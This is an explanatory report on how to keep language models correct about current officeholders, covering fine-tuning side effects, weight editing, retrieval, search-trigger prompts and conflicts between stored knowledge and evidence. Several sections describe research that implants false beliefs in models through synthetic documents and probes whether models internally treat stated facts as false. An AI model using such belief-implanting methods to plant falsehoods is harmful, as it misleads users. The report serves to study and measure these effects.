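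Damage also grows with the number of edits. When Zhong and colleagues edited one case at a time with MEND, GPT-J answered 38.2% of the multi-step questions with the steps written out. That fell to 17.4% with 100 cases edited together and 4.6% with all 1,868. MEMIT, built for large batches, went from 4.8% to zero. One new president doesn't require a large batch, but an update covering the 1,342 offices and companies in Elbadry and colleagues' study would. The fine-tuning baseline's low scores are less informative, since Yang and colleagues later showed how much the order of training had lowered such baselines' scores.

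Fine-tuning on a large set of documents can also weaken other abilities. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment on questions about long stories, the average score on six general benchmarks fell by 7.1 percentage points. Training on 449 million tokens of synthetic text caused 6.3 points of the drop, and preference training caused the other 0.8. A correction about one president needs a tiny fraction of that text. Training too long on preferences also made the model more likely to repeat itself until it reached the length limit, which happened in 2.8% of answers at the best point in training and 14% at the end.

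An average gain can also hide losses. When Shepard trained a cartridge on patient records, accuracy rose by 10.5 points over 1,000 answers. The trained version corrected 195 of the untrained version's wrong answers but got 90 of its right answers wrong. The model's weights did not change in this experiment, but comparing individual answers before and after training is also useful for fine-tuning.

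### Whether new facts encourage invention

Training a model to state a fact missing from its weights may also teach it to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Yamamoto and Kawahara cite a 2024 paper by Gekhman and colleagues as evidence that learning new knowledge increases hallucination. For the president, the risk should depend on why the old answer was wrong. If the model's data end in 2023, every training example trains it to assert something unfamiliar. If its data included the inauguration but Biden's name had the higher probability, training mostly strengthens existing knowledge. In either case, one office adds little new information, and an update covering thousands of little-known offices would be riskier.

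Sutradhar and Roger found a related kind of damage. Training a model on documents about a single false fact made it worse at telling real names from invented ones. To measure this, they had the model complete the sentence "Is e real or fictional? It is", with the name of a person, place or thing in place of e, and recorded the probability it gave to "real". The score is the average probability for 24 real names minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Results on three standard benchmarks hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would have missed the damage.

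The researchers trained on claims that conflicted with the real world or described events that never happened, so a true fact might not have this effect. But synthetic documents about a real president can contain invented bills, officials and quotations. Labelling them as fiction may not help. When Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying it was synthetic and false, the model still adopted the more plausible claims about as firmly as before. Only claims that flatly contradicted basic knowledge became harder to implant. Real news articles are a safer source when there are enough of them, and someone should check the details of any generated documents. A developer can also add the names of some invented politicians to the real-or-fictional test and run it before and after the update.

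### Whether the correction holds under challenge

A corrected model should not go back to answering "Joe Biden" when a user asks "Are you sure?" Slocum and colleagues tested how firmly models held 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Two groups of these facts resemble a change of president. The first consists of events after the model's cutoff, which nothing in its training data contradicts. Trump's second term is such an event for a model with a 2023 cutoff. The second consists of false accounts of events before the cutoff, which some of the training data contradicts. Correcting a model that has learned to deny that Trump won is similar, because the correction also has to overcome contrary training.

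Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept asserting facts of both kinds in a debate, and longer reasoning rarely changed their position either. The researchers trained Qwen 3 32B on six false facts, none of them about events after its cutoff, and told it to examine its knowledge critically before answering, using up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed sides in at most 10% of its reasoning texts. This stability is useful when a trained-in correction is right, but a developer can't rely on longer reasoning to undo a mistaken one.

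The researchers also looked for traces of the training inside the network. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, each time testing on a subject the probe had not seen. The probes recognised most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A plausible, recent event can therefore be stored much like ordinary knowledge, at least as far as a linear probe can detect.

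A developer can estimate how hard a new fact will be to implant from the probability the model assigns to it before the training. That probability predicted success fairly well on most measures, with r² near 0.6 (1 would be a perfect prediction). Asking the model to rate the claim's plausibility worked less well. For the president, the developer could compare the model's probabilities for "Trump won the 2024 election" and "Trump lost the 2024 election". If the second is much higher, the correction probably needs more examples.

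Slocum and colleagues' results are less informative about weight editing. The editing method did badly when models were challenged, but the researchers had to split stories of several paragraphs into one-sentence edits, which lost much of the context. A short fact like "The president of the United States is Donald Trump" suits the method far better. Since the facts in the main tests were false, the results may also understate how well a true correction would hold. Someone who argues against a real inauguration has fewer genuine contradictions to point to, and a web search will support the model's answer.

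Sutradhar and Roger used a simpler test that would suit the president question. They asked the model about a claim, told it that reliable sources disagreed, and then told it to correct itself. A model passed only if it asserted the claim at first and again after each objection. A fair version for officeholders also needs a case in which the user is right. For example, if the system prompt gives a date in March 2029, the model should agree with a user who says that Trump's term has ended.

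A model might also repeat the new answer while still treating it as false internally. The researchers checked for this with a *Jacobian lens*, which translates hidden states from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. When the original model read text asserting a false fact, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up much more often than usual. This did not happen in a model trained on documents about that fact. The lens might also help test Willison's suggestion that some models learned to deny Trump's victory. A learned denial would be more likely if such words came up more often for "Trump won in 2024" than for equally recent election results elsewhere, while a low count would favour thin coverage in the training data as the explanation.

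### When the correction turns up elsewhere

Training on one subject can make the model bring it up too often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to treat Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, as a success in clinical trials. The model mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The trained model made slightly more such mentions than the original even with the marker and the web text that the researchers added to prevent them. A model trained on thousands of documents about Trump's inauguration might likewise mention the inauguration when someone asks about careers in government.

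The number of documents matters too. Slocum and colleagues usually trained on 40,000, but between 2,000 and 10,000 were enough to implant plausible facts. Reducing the number from 40,000 to 8,000 made the model much less likely to bring up the subject unprompted, but also weakened the implanted belief somewhat. For a true and plausible fact like a new president, the smaller set seems the better starting point. The documents should also describe the change plainly. The synthetic ones used words of surprise far more often than web text does, and the trained models often revealed the implanted fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

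The learning rate affects how widely a model applies a fact it was trained on. Sutradhar and Roger wanted their model to accept a false fact only when it appeared in a tag in the prompt. This worked at the lowest of three learning rates, but when they doubled or quadrupled the rate, the model began to assert facts from its training even without the tag. A correction with dates is also conditional, since the model should connect Trump with 2025 and Biden with 2023. Too high a learning rate might lead the model to answer "Trump" for other years too. Nobody seems to have tested this with officeholders, but the questions about the past would reveal the problem.

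Dates in the examples can also affect answers unrelated to the president. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted the years in a set of example conversations, the model changed its answer about the current year to match. Their dataset was large and had years in about a quarter of its examples, so a hundred questions about the presidency would probably have a weaker effect. But if every example in an update treats early 2025 as the present, the model may learn that date along with the president's name. Varying the dates should reduce this risk, and the developer can check by asking the updated model what year it is, with no date in the prompt.

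### After the next round of training

A correction that passes every test on release can weaken when the developer trains the model again. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiment, ordinary preference training penalised correct answers for their style, which undid much of what the model had just learned. Later training for shorter or friendlier replies could weaken a correction to the president's name in a similar way, but none of these experiments follows one correction through a developer's usual sequence of later training.

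If the old name returns, the model may still have the new one in its weights. Yamamoto and Kawahara express the chance of a right answer as

P(right answer) = P(fact stored) × P(fact given when asked | fact stored).

Suppose the model has stored 95% of the updated facts and gives 90% of those when asked, so it answers 85.5% of the questions correctly. If later training reduces the 90% to 60%, the score falls to 57% although no fact has disappeared from the weights. A developer can quickly check whether the new president is still stored by adding "As of March 2025" to the question. If the model then answers Trump, the fact is still there, and a small amount of preference training may be enough to restore the correct answer to the undated question. If it still answers Biden, the fact may be missing or the date may be too weak a cue, so the developer should try several other wordings before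 running another round of document training.

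## Letting the model look the answer up

With *retrieval*, the software fetches the fact from an outside source, usually the web, when a user asks. The developer doesn't have to replace the president's name on 20 January 2029, as they would with a system prompt note or a trained-in correction, which both store the name in advance. One search tool also covers every office, including the governorships and football coaching jobs that nobody would list in a prompt.

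An error at any step of retrieval can bring back the old name. The system first decides whether to search. If it does, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the model reads text from those pages in its context before writing an answer. The query itself can contain the mistake. If a user asks what the president is doing today, a model that still has Biden as president may search for "Biden schedule" and find nothing that corrects it.

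### Three wrong answers about the pope

In May and June 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news, including "Who is the Pope?" Francis had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reproduces three replies from the end of May that still named Francis. The replies seem to have gone wrong at different steps.

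| Assistant | What the reply contained besides Francis's name | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | No links, only advice to look for articles on a Dutch broadcaster's website | It did not search |
| ChatGPT | A link to the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster | It used an irrelevant page |
| Copilot | The date of Francis's death, with a link to his Wikipedia article | It had the newer fact and still gave the older one |

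Copilot's reply, like Meta AI's in January 2025, gives the old name first and then the news that contradicts it. The journalists had asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible, which may explain how ChatGPT arrived at an article about Yle. Ordinary users don't add such a request, so the test may exaggerate some faults.

Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 replies to a common set of questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the replies and a significant inaccuracy in 20%. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31%. The EBU lists outdated information among the most common inaccuracies but does not count it separately. The German broadcaster DW reported that ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. ChatGPT also named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had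 replaced him, and Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one.

Some of the sources were outdated. Copilot told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. In another case, Gemini cited a White House page that had the correct information but still treated Trump's re-election as a future possibility.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of replies to the BBC's own questions with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. Developers have replaced the models several times since then. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025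 figures in July 2026.

### The attack on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Wired called this expected behaviour, because that version's training data ended in September 2024.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed this explanation in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web this time and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blamed the earlier error on inconsistent decisions about when to search rather than old data.

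The comparison uses one reply from each date, and OpenAI may have adjusted its search settings in between. But that would also be a change to search, not to the model's weights. The error required old training data, since a model trained on news of the raid would have had no basis for denying it. But old data alone cannot explain why the same question got a wrong answer one day and a right one two days later.

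Perplexity, which advertises answers drawn from the web in real time, also got it wrong. Its reply rejected the premise of the question, named Maduro as president "as of late 2025", and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. A Perplexity spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", so it used less computing power to answer it. Factors unrelated to the age of a fact can therefore affect whether a chatbot looks it up.

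Searching costs money and delays the reply, so chatbots don't do it for every question, and the companies do not disclose what triggers a search. The Tow Center calls it a product defect when a chatbot fails to search for the answer to a plain news question. That seems fair, because the companies advertise the feature and users cannot tell beforehand whether a question will trigger it.

Unlike Wired's question, which mentioned an event the model had no record of, "Who is the president of Venezuela?" contains no hint that the model's knowledge may be outdated. Elbadry and colleagues found that models are often as confident in an outdated name as in the right one, so a system that searches only when the model is unsure will skip many questions that need a search.

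### Estimating whether a fact has expired

A system can instead search when a fact is likely to have changed since training, however sure the model is of its answer. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, made an early attempt. They trained a small language model to estimate how long a statement stays true, using periods taken from Wikidata and news articles. The version that worked best for this purpose gives a probability to each of 13 durations, from seconds to centuries. If c is the model's confidence in its stored answer, d the duration of the fact and m the time since training, the adjusted confidence is

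c′ = c × P(d ≥ m).

Suppose a model is 90% confident of an officeholder's name three years after its training, and the predictor gives a 40% chance that such a fact lasts at least three years. Multiplying the two gives an adjusted confidence of 36%.

The test of this idea used 322 questions, with models trained on answers from 2018 and graded against the answers for 2021. Nearly half of the answers had changed. One model first answered from its weights. If the predictor estimated at least a 50% chance that the fact had changed, a second model answered again using Wikipedia pages from 2021.

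| When the system searched | Share of questions searched | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 17.4% |
| Always | 100% | 19.6% |
| When the fact had probably changed | 45.7% | 20.5% |

Selective searching was not clearly more accurate than constant searching, since the last two rows differ by about three questions, but it used less than half as many searches. All the scores are low because the models were weak by current standards, and the second model often failed to find the answer even with newer pages. GPT-4 had the opposite fault on these questions, declining to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed but also 79% of those whose answers had not.

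The method measures a fact's duration from the end of training, not from the day the fact became true. In Meta's case, the model's data ended in December 2023 and the question was asked 13 months later, on 23 January 2025. A predictor that correctly put a presidential term at four years would not trigger a search, even though Biden's term, which began in January 2021, had ended three days before the question. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that the start date should count but left it out for simplicity.

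Elbadry and colleagues also acknowledge that a fact may change earlier than expected. The death of a pope or the capture of a president has no scheduled date. Suppose the papacy changes hands once every ten years on average. Their formula then gives a 14% chance, 1 − exp(−0.15), of a change within 18 months of the cutoff, far below the 50% threshold.

The threshold could be much lower, though. If a search always finds the right answer, it is worth making whenever

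P(changed) > cost of a search / cost of an outdated answer.

A developer who considers an outdated answer 50 times as bad as an unnecessary search should have the model search whenever the probability that its answer is outdated exceeds 2%. The question of who is pope meets that threshold. The exact ratio is a matter of judgement, but a 50% threshold makes sense only if an unnecessary search is half as bad as an outdated answer.

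### Sorting questions by how often the answer changes

Estimating a duration requires a candidate answer. Before the model answers, a system can also judge from the question alone how soon the answer is likely to change. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) tests this with RecencyQA, a set of 4,031 questions sorted into twelve classes, from "within an hour" to "never". The US presidency, for example, changes every few years, and the chemical symbol for gold never does. Llama 3.3 labelled each question 13 times, and its most frequent choice became the label. When graduate students checked 240 questions, their majority choice matched the label 76% of the time.

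Six open models then classified the questions. Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, was the best at choosing the exact class. After seeing a few examples, it matched the label in 52% of cases and came within one class in 79%. Many near misses would do no harm. For example, a model whose training ended a year ago should search for an answer that changes weekly just as it would for one that changes daily. For the presidency, the system also needs today's date and the model's cutoff, because an answer that changes every few years requires a search only if enough time has passed since the cutoff.

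Circumstances can also move a question to another class. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table changes by the hour, but only during the Games. Piryani and colleagues gave Gemma 3 each of the 1,121 such questions in RecencyQA with two descriptions of the situation that called for different classes. The model chose the right class for 47% of the questions with one description and 45% with the other, but got both right for only 15%. Independent errors would have given about 21%, so the model tended to keep the same class when the situation changed.

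"Who is the president of Venezuela?" became that kind of question on 3 January 2026. The answer usually stays correct for months, but on that day it could change within hours. A classifier given only the question cannot detect this difference without a feed of current headlines or some hint in what the user wrote. The researchers also recorded only how models classified questions, not whether they searched, which is the decision that matters.

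### From offering a search to searching at once

Developers can also use the system prompt to tell a model when to search. Breunig compared the search instructions in two prompts that users had extracted from Claude. Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to answer most questions from its own knowledge and to "simply OFFER to search" if a search might help but was not obviously needed. It told Claude 4 to "search immediately" for time-sensitive topics.

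The older prompt also repeatedly reminded Claude not to search for things it already knew. These reminders would have prevented many pointless searches, but a model with the old president's name in its weights cannot tell that the name is outdated. Anthropic did not leave it to search to identify the president. The extracted prompt for Sonnet 3.7, unlike the published one, names Trump as president, although the model's training cutoff was before the election. So Anthropic also used the note to supply a fact missing from the training data, as well as to bring out facts already there.

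Later prompts apparently go further. According to elvec1o's unofficial comparison, *Claude Opus 4.7*, the April 2026 prompt has a new block called "search_first" at the top of its behaviour instructions. In *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an anonymous comparison of later prompts on Diffchecker, this block requires Claude to search for present-day facts, such as who holds a position, however confident it is. That addresses the problem directly, because the decision to search no longer depends on the model's confidence.

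The evidence for this wording is thin because the wording comes from extracted text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) questioned Claude Fable 5.1 and got a similar account of how its prompt is built, though this too is a model's description of its own prompt. According to that account, Anthropic adds separate, unpublished blocks for web search and other features when they are turned on.

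Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports one measurement of how often Claude searches. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic tested more than 600 prompts about candidates, polls and voting. Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. Sonnet 4.6, the older model, searched slightly more often even though, by elvec1o's comparison, its system prompt lacked the "search_first" block. The block may therefore matter less than its wording suggests, but Anthropic does not state which system prompts it used in the test.

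At a 92% search rate, 8 users in 100 still get an answer from the model's weights. The rate may be lower for "Who is the president?" because all three prompts that Anthropic quotes mention the 2026 midterms, a strong cue that the answer is recent. Anthropic measured only whether the model searched, not whether its answer was right.

### When the evidence does not change the answer

Even when a search returns the right page, the model may keep its old answer. This is the same context-memory conflict, with a web page in place of the developer's note. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with recent news. They collected 3,995 true statements about events in 2024 and 2025, all later than the training data of the seven models they tested. For each model, they took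 only statements it had judged false, supplied the correct evidence, and asked again.

The table's middle columns separate statements a model had called false on every attempt from those on which its answer had varied.

| Model | Corrected, if always judged false before | Corrected, if verdict had varied | Still wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 99% | 3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 91% | 79% | 11% |
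| DeepSeek-V3 | 47% | 68% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 54% | 68% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 24% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 27% | 75% |

In five of the seven models, a firm wrong verdict was harder to correct than a wavering one, but the differences between models were much larger than this effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the Gemini assistant in the BBC's part of the 2025 test, rejected nearly three quarters of the true statements even when given the evidence. Its successor, Gemini 3, sometimes treated search results about Trump's second term as satire.

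Llama 3's result is less impressive than it looks because every statement was true, so a model that tends to answer "true" whenever it sees evidence would score well. In another part of the study, the researchers gave models false evidence against their correct verdicts. Llama 3 kept only 30% of its firm, correct verdicts, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-V3. A chatbot that behaved like Llama 3 would accept a report of the inauguration, but it might also accept a hoax about a resignation.

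The researchers propose a way to choose between stored knowledge and evidence. The model judges a statement several times without the evidence and several times with it, and each time the software records the probability p of "true". The instability of a set of runs is

J = H(average p) − average H(p),

where H is the entropy, which is 0 for a certain verdict and 1 for an even split. The software keeps the stored verdict if J without evidence minus J with evidence is below a threshold of about −0.07, that is, if the evidence makes the verdict clearly less stable. On six models, this gave the best or nearly the best accuracy in five cases, averaged over true and false evidence.

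When a model's knowledge of the president is outdated, its stability is as poor a guide as its confidence, and the rule could choose the wrong verdict. Suppose a model gives "Trump is president" a probability of 2% in each of five runs without evidence, so J is 0. After reading a news article, it gives 90% in three runs and 10% in two. The average probability is 58%, which has an entropy of 0.98, while the average entropy of the individual runs is 0.47, so J is 0.51. The difference is −0.51, so the software keeps the old verdict, even though the article led to the right one in three of the five runs.

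### Who has no search

Some people use a chatbot that cannot look anything up. Anthropic lets users of its own apps switch web search off. The travel agency that builds its assistant on Claude gets neither Anthropic's search instructions nor its note about the president. The agency has to add a search tool itself and decide when the model should use it. A downloaded model running on a laptop also answers from its weights alone, unless the surrounding software provides a search.

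Other chatbots search only a fixed collection of documents. A shop's assistant may search product manuals, which do not mention the president. The America.gov chatbot answers from government websites, which include documents from Trump's years out of office. Developers of such chatbots can add a short list of officeholders to the collection, with the date each took office. The list needs the same upkeep as a note in the system prompt, but it can cover hundreds of offices without lengthening every conversation, because the software fetches only the entry relevant to the question.
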